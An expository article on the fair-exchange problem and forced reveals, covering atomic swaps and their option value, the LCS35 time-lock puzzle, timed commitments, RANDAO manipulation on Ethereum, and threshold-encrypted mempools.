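Sealed bids can settle who wins an auction and at what price, but the winner must still pay and the seller must hand over the item. If they distrust each other, neither wants to go first. Two agents that sign a contract or trade coins face the same difficulty, which computer scientists call the fair-exchange problem. A solution must ensure that each side receives the other's item if and only if it gives up its own.

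*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, splits the problem into three requirements. First, if both sides follow the protocol and the items match their descriptions, both get what they wanted. Second, a side that follows the protocol can always finish, with either a success or an abort. Third, if the other side cheats, the honest side loses nothing of value. A commitment scheme doesn't meet the third requirement, because whoever opens second can leave after seeing what the other side revealed.

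### Why messages alone are not enough

In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange just by sending each other messages. Suppose Alice can first use Bob's item after receiving message n from him. Bob can first use Alice's item after a different message, because only the receiver learns anything from a message. If that message comes before message n, Bob can use her item and withhold message n. If it comes later, Alice can use his item and withhold the message he needs.

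The argument assumes that nobody outside the exchange helps, at least one party may stop on purpose, nobody can take back a delivered item, and a single message turns an item from useless to usable. It does not assume a slow network. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that even when messages arrive on time, no solution exists unless all the participants trust some identified process in advance. Better cryptography can't remove this requirement, just as it can't remove Cleve's bound on coin flips.

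In 1999, Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner found a different obstacle, which Torabi Dashti and Mauw's survey *Fair Exchange* distinguishes from the first. It arises when nobody is malicious but a computer may crash and messages may take any length of time. If Alice hears nothing, she can't tell whether Bob has crashed or his message is late. She may wait forever, or give up on an exchange that he has already completed. Pagnia and Gärtner showed that a solution to fair exchange would also solve consensus, the problem of getting computers to agree on one value, which is impossible under these conditions. Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008) later showed in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* that neither problem is strictly harder, since some tools for detecting crashes are enough to solve only fair exchange and others only consensus.

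### Releasing a signature bit by bit

A protocol can get around Even and Yacobi's argument by having no decisive message. In *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985), Alice makes up, say, 20 pairs of random secrets and declares herself bound by the contract if Bob can show both secrets of any pair. Bob does the same. They use oblivious transfer to give each other one secret from every pair, without the sender learning which one. Then they take turns sending the next bit of every secret.

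Bob already has one secret from each of the 20 pairs, so he can check the bits of those secrets. To leave him without a complete pair, Alice must falsify the other secret in every pair, but she has to guess which one that is. She guesses right all 20 times with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

If Bob stops just after receiving a bit, he has one bit fewer to guess than Alice, so he needs half as much work to complete a pair. Suppose he is missing 39 bits and she is missing 40. At a million guesses per second, he needs at most 6.4 days and she needs at most 12.7. But if his computer is a thousand times faster than hers, he needs at most about nine minutes. The protocol has no trusted party, but it assumes that both sides have about the same computing power.

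### An arbiter who acts only in disputes

If two parties trust the same arbiter, each can send it their item, and the arbiter forwards the items once it has both. According to *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), the arbiter must be trustworthy, have no interest except in completing the exchange, and have enough power over both sides to enforce it. Using an arbiter for every exchange is expensive, so an "optimistic" protocol calls on it only when something goes wrong.

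The arbiter must then be able to repair a half-finished exchange. Pagnia and colleagues explain that it can do so by producing the missing item or revoking the delivered one. A card payment can be revoked for some weeks, so the buyer can safely pay first. If the arbiter can produce an item, its owner should send it only after receiving the other side's item.

*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, describes a protocol in which an arbiter can supply an ordinary signature if its signer withholds it. Alice encrypts her signature with the arbiter's public key and sends it to Bob with a proof that a valid signature is inside. He can check the proof but cannot read the signature. He sends his signature, and she then sends hers unencrypted. If she doesn't, Bob takes the encrypted copy to the arbiter, which decrypts it in return for his signature and keeps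 his signature for Alice. If Bob stops responding before he sends his signature, Alice can ask the arbiter to end the exchange. Neither side has to wait for a fixed deadline, but the arbiter must be honest and eventually reachable.

Even this design can give one party an advantage. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, if a player holds off from calling the arbiter, at some point the opponent alone can decide whether the contract takes effect. The exchange of signatures is still fair, but the opponent can look for a better offer before deciding.

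### Alice's 48 hours and Bob's 24

A blockchain can also serve as the arbiter, as *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) describes. If both assets are on the same ledger, a smart contract can hold them and transfer both in one transaction. Alice and Bob then trust the computers that jointly run the ledger, instead of a particular company. If the assets are on different ledgers, neither ledger can detect what happens on the other.

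The usual solution is the hashed timelock contract, which a user called TierNolan first proposed on a Bitcoin forum. The contract holds an asset under two conditions that Herlihy (2018), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, calls the hashlock and the timelock. Anyone who submits a secret with the right hash before the deadline triggers a transfer to the other party. Otherwise, the owner gets the asset back. (The timelock is only a deadline that the ledger enforces, unlike a time-lock puzzle, which delays a reveal through computation.)

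Suppose Alice has $2,000 in digital dollars on one ledger, and Bob has a coin worth $2,000 on another:

1. Alice picks a random 256-bit secret s and publishes its hash, h. She locks her dollars under h for 48 hours.
2. Bob waits until the first ledger confirms her contract, checks its terms, and locks his coin under the same h. His contract expires at hour 24.
3. Alice submits s to Bob's contract and receives the coin. This makes s public.
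4. Bob submits s to Alice's contract before hour 48 and receives the dollars.

The hash h is a commitment to s, which is random enough to need no separate nonce. The swap works because Alice can collect the coin only by revealing s, which Bob needs to get paid. The hash binds Alice only to s, so the two contracts are needed to commit the money.

Their deadlines must differ because Bob claims second. If both contracts expired at hour 24, Alice could submit s a minute before the deadline, take the coin, and reclaim her dollars before Bob's transaction went through. The extra 24 hours give him time to see s and use it. Alice must also lock first. If she only told Bob the hash and he locked first, she could take his coin without ever locking her dollars.

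The table shows what happens when somebody stops, ignoring transaction fees.

| What goes wrong | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob never locks his coin | Her dollars, at hour 48 | His coin |
| Alice never submits s | Her dollars, at hour 48 | His coin, at hour 24 |
| Alice submits s too late for the hour-24 deadline | Nothing | His coin and her dollars |
| Alice collects the coin, and Bob stays offline past hour 48 | The coin and her dollars | Nothing |

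In the first case, Alice pays fees to lock and reclaim her money, while Bob pays nothing. *Open problems in cross-chain protocols* (2021) calls this a draining attack.

In the last two cases, the party that stops or acts late bears the loss, which Herlihy considers acceptable. But that party may be an honest one whose computer crashed, so "atomic" is too strong a word if it suggests that both transfers happen or neither does. The swap avoids Pagnia and Gärtner's obstacle by assuming that both parties stay online and that both ledgers process transactions on time. If the first ledger is so congested that Bob's claim takes more than a day, he can lose his asset and get nothing in return, even if he made no mistake.

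Herlihy extends the method to longer chains of transfers. In his example, Alice pays Bob in a minor cryptocurrency, Bob pays Carol in bitcoins, and Carol transfers the title of her Cadillac to Alice. If each step takes at most a time Δ, their contracts expire after 6Δ, 5Δ and 4Δ, respectively. Alice reveals the secret to get the title, Carol then uses it to collect the bitcoins, and Bob uses it to collect Alice's payment. Herlihy proves that such a swap can be atomic only if a chain of transfers leads from every participant to every other. Otherwise, some group gives assets to the rest and gets nothing back, so it does better by keeping its assets.

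### Alice's free option

Herlihy's proof that nobody gains by deviating assumes that everybody still prefers the swap to no swap, since they agreed to it. A price change within a day can reverse that preference. Suppose Bob locks his coin at hour 2. He can't withdraw it for the next 22 hours, but Alice can watch the market. If the coin rises to $2,200, she submits s and gains $200. If it falls to $1,800, the contracts allow a selective abort, so she withholds s, waits for her refund, and can buy the same coin elsewhere for $200 less.

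An American call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a fixed price at any time before a deadline. Alice has that right, and *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (2022) notes that she pays no premium for it. If the two prices above are equally likely, her option is worth (200 + 0)/2, or $100. Bob loses $100 on average compared with keeping his coin.

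A 10 percent move in a day is large, even for a cryptocurrency. By a standard approximation, an option to buy at the current price is worth 0.4 times that price times the standard deviation of its percentage change over the option's life. With a daily standard deviation of 3 percent, Alice's 22-hour option is worth about $23. If Bob waited until hour 20 to lock his coin, her option would last only four hours and be worth about $10.

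Bob gains twice by waiting, because he has an option of his own until he locks his coin. If the price rises before then, he can keep the coin while Alice's dollars stay locked. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya, 2020) models both choices by working backwards from the last decision. In the model, the price moves randomly and each agent attaches some extra value to completing the swap. If that extra value is 2 percent of what Alice receives, and the cost of waiting is negligible, she will claim the coin as long as it is worth at least $1,961. Xu and colleagues find that either agent may withdraw because of a price change, without any malice.

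The problem is older than blockchains. Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a seller who signs a letter under which the buyer will own a property, and owe a stated sum, as soon as the buyer also signs. The exchange is fair because the buyer can't get the property without owing the money. But the buyer can take years to decide, and meanwhile the seller can't safely sell to anyone else. With a deadline, a party in the buyer's position can still wait before deciding, but not for as long.

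### What the option should cost

Han and colleagues priced the swap with the Cox-Ross-Rubinstein model, according to *Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022). The model links many small up-or-down price moves like the single one above, and works backwards from the deadline to find the option's value. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that a premium of 2 percent "is often appropriate", which is $40 on Alice's swap. By the approximation above, this would be the right price for a 22-hour option on a coin with a daily standard deviation of just over 5 percent, but too much for a less volatile coin, so a fixed percentage works only for particular coins and deadlines.

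The simplest remedy is to make Alice buy the option. In a proposal by Liu, she pays Bob a nonrefundable premium in advance. In the example with two equally likely prices, $100 would compensate him exactly. But if she sends the money directly, he can take it and never lock his coin. *Atomic Swaptions* (2018) solves this by nesting two swaps, so that the first pays Bob the premium and funds the second in the same step.

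The protocol in *Failure is (literally) an Option* uses refundable deposits instead. Alice deposits two premiums together, say $40 for her own failure and $20 to match Bob's, and Bob deposits $20. They lock the dollars and the coin only after making these deposits. If Bob fails to lock his coin, Alice receives his $20. If Alice fails to reveal the secret, Bob receives her $60. But without the secret he can't complete his side either, so she receives his $20, and he gains $40 overall.

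Like the fines for unopened bids, this deposit changes Alice's incentives. She now walks away only if the coin falls below $1,960, so she would still leave at $1,800. On average, the deposit reduces Bob's loss in the two-price example from $100 to $80. The loss would disappear only if she had to forfeit $200, because she would then gain nothing by leaving. A deposit large enough to cover any fall in price would be a full strategic commitment, but it would tie up a lot of money. One proposal requires collateral worth at least as much as the assets being traded. Xu and colleagues object that a trader would then have to sell a holding in several transactions, each using only about half of what remained.

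Other designs make the option shorter or smaller. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* lets a party who no longer likes the deal cancel it, and charges a premium only for leaving the other party's assets locked. Robinson proposes splitting a swap into many small ones. If Alice and Bob split their trade into a hundred swaps of $20, walking away affects only the current $20, much as a party who stops partway through the gradual release of a signature gains only one bit. But they would pay fees on all hundred swaps.

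### What a ledger can and cannot observe

A hash lock is one kind of conditional commitment, which releases something if a stated digital event occurs. An agent could promise a payment if three of five named directors sign an approval, or if nobody outbids it by Friday in an auction on the same ledger. Once the agent has locked the money in a contract that it can't cancel, it can't break the promise. The contract must be able to check the condition.

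| Condition | What the contract can check |
|---|---|
| Somebody knows a secret | Whether a submitted string has the right hash |
| A person or agent approves | Whether the right key signed the message |
| A deadline has passed | The ledger's own clock |
| A payment arrived on the same ledger | The payment itself |
| A payment arrived on another ledger | Only a secret or proof that somebody submits |
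| A flight was late, or a price passed $2,000 | Only whether a chosen reporter signed a statement that it did |

The arrangement in the last row again requires a trusted party, because the contract can verify the reporter's signature but not whether the flight was late. Programmers call such a reporter an oracle, and a dishonest one can trigger the payment at any time.

Digital goods are a partial exception. Pagnia and colleagues show how to turn the sale of a product into the sale of its decryption key. Bob sends Alice an encrypted file, and she locks her payment under the hash of the key. He has to reveal the key to get paid, and she can then decrypt the file. The contract checks only the key, so the file could still be worthless. If a trusted source has published the correct file's hash, Bob can add a cryptographic proof that the encrypted file matches it. No such check exists for a description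 like "high performance". Bob could easily pass a test that only looks for certain keywords by writing nonsense that contains them.

For physical goods, the limitation is more severe. Some escrow contracts require deposits from both sides and destroy all the money unless both confirm the delivery. Suppose Alice locks a price of $100 and a deposit of $100, and Bob locks a deposit of $100 but ships nothing. Alice loses $200 if she refuses to confirm, but only $100 if she falsely confirms. If she cares only about money, she confirms, and Bob gets the $100 price. *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (2021) proves that no escrow contract between rational parties avoids this kind of extortion without a third party. A commitment scheme doesn't help, because the contract can't distinguish an honest confirmation from a forced one.

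Herlihy's Cadillac example assumes that Carol, Alice and Bob live in a state that records car titles on a blockchain, so the contract can transfer the title when it receives the secret, but not the car itself. If Carol keeps the keys, Alice needs a court that accepts the blockchain record and can make Carol hand them over.

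## The LCS35 time capsule: reveals forced by computation

A sender who refuses to open a commitment can lose a deposit or be punished by a court, but neither penalty can recover the message. Some schemes instead use a forced reveal, in which the message becomes readable even if the sender refuses. One method seals the message so that anyone can recover it by running a computer for long enough.

The best-known test of this method began in April 1999, when MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science (LCS) marked its 35th anniversary by filling a time capsule with items from Bill Gates, Tim Berners-Lee and others. The laboratory promised to open the capsule when somebody solved LCS35, a puzzle that the cryptographer Ron Rivest had designed to last another 35 years. It was solved after 20, as MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* announced in 2019.

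### Ten squarings modulo 77

The design was three years old by then. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to "send information into the future", for example to seal a bid until an auction closes or a diary for fifty years. They rejected the obvious approach of encrypting the message with a key short enough to guess. At a million guesses per second, one computer needs about 19 hours on average to find a 37-bit key, but a thousand computers sharing the search need about a minute, and a lucky guess could find the key almost immediately.

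A time-lock puzzle replaces the guessing with a chain of steps that the solver has to take in order. The setter publishes a number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and a number t. The solver must find the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by n. This means starting with 2 and squaring t times, keeping only the remainder after each step. For n = 77 and t = 10, the chain is

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

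Each squaring needs the previous result, so a second computer would have nothing to work on.

The setter knows that 77 is 7 · 11 and can skip the chain. Of the numbers below 77, φ(77) = 6 · 10 = 60 share no factor with it, so by Euler's theorem 2^60 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. This means only the exponent's remainder on division by 60 matters. The exponent here is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. The same shortcut takes a fraction of a second when t is in the trillions. To use it, a solver would have to find φ(n), which is as hard as factoring n.

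To seal a key of 30, the setter adds the answer and publishes 46, and the solver subtracts 16 at the end. (A solver of this toy puzzle could also notice that the remainders repeat every four squarings. With large random primes, the cycle is almost certainly too long to find.)

Rivest and colleagues knew no good way to run the squarings in parallel, but they did not prove that the squarings must take place in order. Cryptographers have since proved that any shortcut limited to a restricted set of algebraic operations would also factor n. A large quantum computer could factor n with Shor's algorithm and open the puzzle almost at once.

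### How 35 years became 20

LCS35 required about 80 trillion squarings. *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, by Rivest, explains how he chose that number. He estimated that a 1999 computer running Java could do 3,000 squarings per second, or 94.6 billion in the first year. He expected computers to become 22 percent faster each year until 2012 and 7.5 percent faster each year after that. On this forecast, a solver who kept buying the newest machine would do more than 90 percent of the work after 2012.

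*LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports two solutions. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computing. He used an ordinary Intel processor and a free arithmetic library, and his answer decoded to a message beginning "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!". A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after two months, using a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip its owner can reconfigure for a single task.

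The table shows the average speeds that these figures imply.

| | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 845 years |
| His forecast for 2019 | 66,000 | 38 years |
| Fabrot | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage | 15 million | 2 months |

Rivest remarked that his estimate of 35 years was within a factor of two, which is generous because about 17 of the 20 years had passed before Fabrot started. Fabrot's home computer was about twelve times as fast as the forecast for 2019, and Cryptophage's chip was about 230 times as fast. Rivest said that the resources needed for a squaring had fallen much further than he predicted. Part of the error may date from 1999, since optimised software would probably have been faster than Java even then.

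Nobody found a way around the 80 trillion squarings, but the estimate of how many years they would take was wrong. Rivest and colleagues had warned in 1996 that this could happen, and thought the method best suited to puzzles that take less than a month. They also expected consumer hardware to be within a small constant factor of an intelligence agency's in speed, but in 2019 a small team's chip was already about 20 times as fast as a home computer.

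Progress on the puzzle also requires somebody to keep computing. If a solver starts a ten-year puzzle five years late, it opens after fifteen years. The sender therefore can't be sure of either the earliest or the latest opening date. When the date matters, Rivest and colleagues recommended using trusted agents who publish keys on schedule, which means relying on people instead of assumptions about hardware.

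Rivest has since set a new puzzle for the capsule. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* says that solving it should take at least 15 years, until 2034, the original target for LCS35.

### A commitment that the receiver can force open

The 1996 puzzle has another weakness when the two sides distrust each other. A receiver might compute for two days and find that the sender had sealed nothing readable or made the chain a thousand times longer than promised. Boneh and Naor solved this problem in *Timed Commitments* (2000). The sender can open a timed commitment in the ordinary way, but if the sender refuses, the receiver can force the commitment open with a long computation, which the sender has proved in advance will work.

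In Boneh and Naor's timed commitments, an honest receiver needs at most time T to force the commitment open. An attacker who has less than a shorter time t learns almost nothing about the message, even with a vast number of processors. The commitment therefore hides the message only for a limited time, though it still binds the sender as usual.

The sender masks the message with bits taken from near the end of a chain of 2^k squarings, where k is typically between 30 and 50. At Fabrot's speed, a chain of 2^30 squarings takes 23 minutes and one of 2^40 takes 16 days. The sender knows the factors of n, so it can compute the end of the chain without doing all the squarings. But it can't reveal the factors to prove that the end is correct, because the receiver could then open the commitment immediately.

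Instead, the sender publishes checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^k squarings. In the chain for 77, the first four checkpoints are 4, 16, 9 and 9, which are 2^2, 2^4, 2^16 and 2^256 modulo 77. Each exponent is the square of the one before, and the sender proves this for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. Forty short proofs cover a chain of about a trillion squarings.

Take the second and third checkpoints, 16 and 9. The sender has to show that the same exponent, here 4, turns 2 into 16 and 16 into 9:

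1. The sender picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2^3 = 8 and 16^3, which leaves 15.
2. The receiver sends a random challenge, say 2.
3. The sender answers with 3 + 2 · 4 = 11.
4. The receiver checks that 2^11 matches 8 · 16^2 and that 16^11 matches 15 · 9^2. Modulo 77, both sides of the first check leave 46 and both sides of the second leave 60.

In a real chain the exponent is enormous, so the sender uses the secret factors to shrink the answer to a manageable size. The receiver must fix its challenge with an ordinary commitment before step 1 so that it can't learn anything extra by choosing a special challenge. The full scheme also excludes values of g that would make a false proof easier. Boneh and Naor run the proof ten times, which requires at most about 1,000 exponentiations by the receiver, and give a cheating sender's chance of success as about 2^−70.

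A forced opening also produces evidence that the recovered message is correct. Only one participant has to do the long computation, and the others can check the result quickly.

### Coins, bids and signatures

Timed commitments give Alice and Bob an almost perfectly fair coin flip in three messages. Alice makes a timed commitment to a bit, Bob replies with his own bit within a few minutes, and Alice then opens hers. The result depends on whether the two bits match. If Alice tries a selective abort, Bob forces her commitment open and gets the same result.

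This doesn't contradict Cleve's lower bound. His proof assumes a player can compute its fallback bit before deciding whether to send the next message. Here, Bob's fallback bit takes hours to compute, and he has only minutes to reply.

Forced opening can replace the fine in the Deferred Revelation Auction, because every sealed bid counts and the seller can't choose which false bids to open. Boneh and Naor note that the commitments must be non-malleable, since a copied bid would otherwise be forced open too. A deposit may still be useful, because if a bidder seals a thousand bids and disappears, someone else has to run a thousand long computations.

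The LCS35 result shows that the delay must be set for the fastest hardware any bidder might own, so that bids stay sealed until bidding closes. If that hardware is 20 times as fast as an ordinary computer, a seal that withstands it for one hour takes an ordinary computer 20 hours to force open.

Boneh and Naor also improved the gradual exchange of signatures, which had favoured the party with more computing power. In their protocol, each party can obtain the other's signature by computing a chain of squarings, and each message halves the recipient's chain. If Bob quits early, Alice needs about twice as long as he does to obtain a signature, however many computers he has. A single computer 20 times as fast would still help him.

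They proved that such a protocol can't be both short and fair. Suppose forging a signature takes W times as long as signing and checking one. In any protocol with k rounds, one party can gain an advantage of at least W^(1/k) in the remaining work. For W = 2^50, that advantage is at least 32 with ten rounds, and lowering the bound to 2 takes 50 rounds.

### Choosing the random number by skipping a block

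*Timed Commitments Revisited* (Ambrona, Beunardeau and Toledo, 2023) gives a simpler definition of timed commitments and two new constructions, and lists unbiased randomness among the uses. Ethereum needs such randomness to decide who adds each block to its blockchain. It divides time into 12-second slots, grouped into epochs of 32. One validator, a participant with at least 32 ether on deposit, may propose a block in each slot. A shared random value called RANDAO determines which validators get the slots.

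Each proposer updates RANDAO by signing the current epoch number, hashing the signature and combining the hash with the running value using XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. A validator's key allows only one valid signature for each epoch, and nobody else can predict it. The public key therefore acts as a commitment and the signature as its opening. A proposer can't alter its contribution but can withhold it by skipping its block.

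Suppose the running value is 0110 and one attacker controls the last two slots of the epoch, with contributions 0011 and 0101.

| Blocks that the attacker publishes | Final value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0110 |
| Only the first | 0101 |
| Only the second | 0011 |
| Both | 0000 |

The attacker can calculate all four values in advance, see which one gives its validators the most slots in a later epoch, and skip blocks accordingly. With the last k slots, it can choose among up to 2^k outcomes, but it loses the reward for every block it skips.

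A validator group with 10 percent of the deposits controls the last slot in one epoch out of ten and the last two in one out of a hundred, so it rarely has many outcomes to choose from. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) calculates the best strategy for an attacker who wants as many slots as possible. With this strategy, an attacker with 10 percent of the deposits gets 10.19 percent of the slots, and an attacker with 20 percent gets 20.68 percent.

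But some slots are worth more than others. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) extends the calculation to the profits that proposers make by choosing and ordering transactions. In one model, 40 percent of a skipped block's reward passes to the next proposer, so an attacker who also holds the next slot loses less by skipping. In another, a run of five or more blocks earns a bonus of ten ordinary rewards. Such a run might let the attacker hold a price feed at a false value long enough to profit.

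The table gives the attacker's gain over honest behaviour, using the lower of the paper's two estimates for the second and third rows.

| Share of deposits | 10% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reward for every block | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| 40 percent of a skipped reward passes on | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Bonus for five blocks in a row | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10.3% | 13.6% |

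Alpturer and colleagues describe the bonus model as an illustration, not a measurement, and say that systematic profits from several blocks in a row are weak on Ethereum today. Still, in the model, the incentive can more than double without any change to RANDAO itself.

There is little sign that anyone has exploited this. Alpturer and Weinberg examined missed blocks over roughly 125,000 epochs, or about 18 months, and found that proposers missed 0.95 percent of blocks on average, with no significant rise in the last slots of an epoch, where manipulation would show. They leave open whether a cheater could profit while keeping the miss rate the same in every slot.

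### Verifiable delay functions

A verifiable delay function takes a fixed number of sequential steps to compute, even with many processors. Each input has one valid output, which anybody can check quickly. MIT CSAIL describes LCS35 as an example, but a public source of randomness also needs a function that works on inputs nobody chose in advance and has no setter who knows a shortcut to the output.

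Repeated squaring can meet these conditions with a proof that, unlike Boneh and Naor's, doesn't require the sender to know the factors of n. Suppose a prover claims that ten squarings modulo 77 lead from 2 to 16. After seeing the claim, a verifier picks a random prime, say 7. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 7 · 146 + 2, the prover sends 2^146 modulo 77, which is 53. The verifier raises 53 to the seventh power, which gives 4 modulo 77, then multiplies by 2^2 and gets 16, as claimed. From the division by 7, the verifier needs only the remainder, 2, which is easy to find even when t, the number of squarings, is in the trillions. A real verifier picks from a huge set of primes, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

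Ethereum could run the final RANDAO value through such a function and use the output to choose proposers. An attacker with the last five slots could still choose among 32 inputs and test them all at once on 32 machines. But if each test takes longer than the minute those slots last, the attacker has to choose an input before seeing any output.

The delay also has an upper limit. Ethereum uses the value from the end of one epoch to choose the proposers two epochs later, which leaves 6.4 minutes for the computation. If an attacker's chip needs just over a minute and an ordinary computer is 20 times slower, the ordinary computer will miss that deadline. At least one honest participant must therefore own hardware nearly as fast as the attacker's, and one is enough because everyone else can check the output. The Ethereum Foundation had reason to find out how fast such hardware could be, and Rivest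 lists its researcher Justin Drake among the members of Cryptophage.

Whoever generates n can also keep its factors and use the shortcut. Designers therefore also proposed functions with no secret factors, including MinRoot, a candidate for Ethereum. In 2024 cryptographers showed that parallel computation can speed up MinRoot and similar functions, which their designers had assumed it could not. The attack does not apply to squaring modulo a number that nobody can factor.

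As of October 2026, Ethereum's proposer selection still relied on RANDAO without a delay function. Alpturer and colleagues tested two remedies that do not need one. Longer epochs reduced the gain from manipulation in every model they tried but did not eliminate it. The other remedy penalises missing any of the last eight slots, with a penalty that is highest for the final slot and grows with the number of misses. Their formula charges 1.125 times a base penalty for skipping only the final block and 2.34 times for skipping the final two. If the base penalty is high enough, honest behaviour becomes the best strategy or very nearly the best.

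Like the ENS deposit, the penalty makes withholding expensive, but an honest proposer whose computer crashes in the last slot pays the same penalty as one who withholds deliberately.

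## Encrypted transactions: reveals forced by a committee

A time-lock puzzle opens without the sender's help, but somebody has to keep computing for as long as the message is meant to stay sealed. With threshold decryption, a committee can open a message in a fraction of a second. The sender encrypts the message so that a set minimum number of committee members must cooperate to read it, and they do so at an agreed moment, whether or not the sender still wants them to. Several blockchains use this method to hide transactions until it is too late for others to trade ahead of them.

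### Trading ahead of a visible order

A new transaction waits in a public list, the mempool, until a validator adds it to a block. Bots read this list. Suppose an exchange contract holds 100 coins and $200,000, and sets prices by keeping the product of the two numbers constant. If Alice spends $10,000, the contract will hold $210,000 and 95.24 coins, so she should get 4.76 coins. But if a bot sees her order and spends $10,000 first, the bot gets the 4.76 coins and Alice gets only 4.33. The bot then sells its coins back for $10,950, a profit of $950 before fees. Traders call this a sandwich attack. Alice can refuse to accept fewer than, say, 4.6 coins, but the bot can still buy just enough to push her down to that limit.

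Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, in *Mempool Privacy via Batched Threshold Encryption*, cite an estimate that users lost $200 million on Ethereum in 2021 through such manipulation. They also describe a developer who finds a flaw in a contract that holds money. The repair is a transaction, so an attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and exploit it before the repair takes effect.

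Plain commit-reveal would hide Alice's order, but it would also give her a free option like the one in an atomic swap. She could seal an order to buy and an order to sell, then open only the one that turned out profitable. If a committee opens both orders, she loses that choice.

### Five steps from key to execution

The ElGamal pair from the first section works as a small example, with group arithmetic modulo 23 and exponent arithmetic modulo 11. The committee has three members, and any two can decrypt.

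1. The members create a key that none of them knows. Each secretly picks a straight line and privately tells every other member its height at that member's number. If the lines are 2 + x, 5 + 3x and 1 + 9x, their sum is 8 + 2x, and members 1, 2 and 3 end up with the heights 10, 1 and 3 as their shares. The secret key is the height at zero, 8. A single share doesn't determine it, because a line through one point can have any height at zero. The members publish 2^2, 2^5 and 2^1, whose product, 3, is the public key.
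2. Alice encrypts the message 5 with nonce 4, which gives the pair (16, 16).
3. The validators fix the pair's place in a block without being able to read it.
4. Once the order is final, members 1 and 2 each raise the first entry to the power of their share and publish the results, 13 and 16. The line's height at zero is twice its height at 1 minus its height at 2, so anyone can combine the results as 13²/16, which is 12.
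5. Dividing Alice's second entry by 12 gives 9, or 2^5. The message is 5, and the network carries it out.

The members publish powers of the first entry but never their shares, so the key stays secret and they can reuse it. Real systems use the same idea to recover an ordinary encryption key, because a transaction is too long to fit in an exponent.

Alice's message is a signed instruction to the ledger, so opening it also carries it out. Binding the message here comes close to binding the agent, though Alice can still make the instruction fail, for example by emptying her account with a transaction that runs first.

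The protection depends on keeping steps 3 and 4 in order. If members released their results for a block that was only proposed, a dishonest validator could propose several blocks, read every transaction in them and commit to none, as zkSecurity's *Encrypted Mempools* warns. Once opened, a transaction must also either run or fail permanently. Otherwise a validator could place Alice's order at the end of an overfull block, where the committee would decrypt it but the network would have no room to run it. Others could then read her order while it waited for the next block. The ciphertext must also name its sender, or a bot could wrap a copy of it in its own transaction and have the committee decrypt it. Naming the bidder in a sealed bid prevents copying in the same way.

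### Shutter's single key for an epoch

Gnosis Chain, a blockchain similar to Ethereum, launched an encrypted mempool in July 2024 using technology from the Shutter Network (Gnosis Chain, 2024). The first committee had seven members, which Shutter calls Keypers. Users send their encrypted transactions to a contract, which fixes their order. The validator whose turn it is waits for the decryption key and can add ordinary transactions only after the decrypted ones. A bot therefore can't trade ahead of Alice, although it can still trade immediately after her.

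In the small example, each member must publish one result per transaction. With 128 members and 512 transactions, that is 65,536 results per block. Shutter reduces this number with identity-based encryption, which *An Anti-Collusion Mechanism for Threshold Encrypted Mempools* describes. The sender encrypts under the committee's public key and a label, and the Keypers can derive a key that opens only messages with that label. In Shutter's early design, the label was the epoch, a fixed stretch of time, so one key opened everything users had encrypted for that epoch.

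Choudhuri and colleagues pointed out that this key also opens transactions that did not get into a block. If 600 users encrypt orders and only 500 fit, the other 100 become public without having run, and bots can trade ahead of them in the next block. A validator could also leave out an order on purpose and read it once the key appeared.

The Shutter team accepts the criticism. *The Road Towards a Distributed Encrypted Mempool on Ethereum*, by Lührs, Bezzenberger and colleagues, describes a mode in which every transaction has its own key. This keeps the leftover transactions private, but the number of messages rises again. Lührs and colleagues consider batched threshold encryption, which Choudhuri and colleagues proposed, a better solution. Each committee member publishes one short message, and together these messages open exactly the transactions in the block. In the original version, each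 member sends 80 bytes however many transactions there are, which cuts communication more than 300-fold for 128 members and 512 transactions. But the committee needs a much more demanding setup and has to repeat part of it every epoch.

### Aptos and its polynomial of tags

Aptos, a blockchain with blocks less than a second apart, runs a batched scheme on its main network. Its validators form the committee and hold shares in proportion to their stakes.

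Every encrypted transaction carries a random number, its tag. If a block contains transactions with tags 3 and 8, the validators form the polynomial f₁(X) = (X − 3)(X − 8), which is zero only at 3 and 8, and jointly sign a short commitment to it. Decrypting a transaction requires this signature and a proof that the polynomial is zero at the transaction's tag. A transaction with tag 4 that was left out of the block stays encrypted, because f₁(4) = −4.

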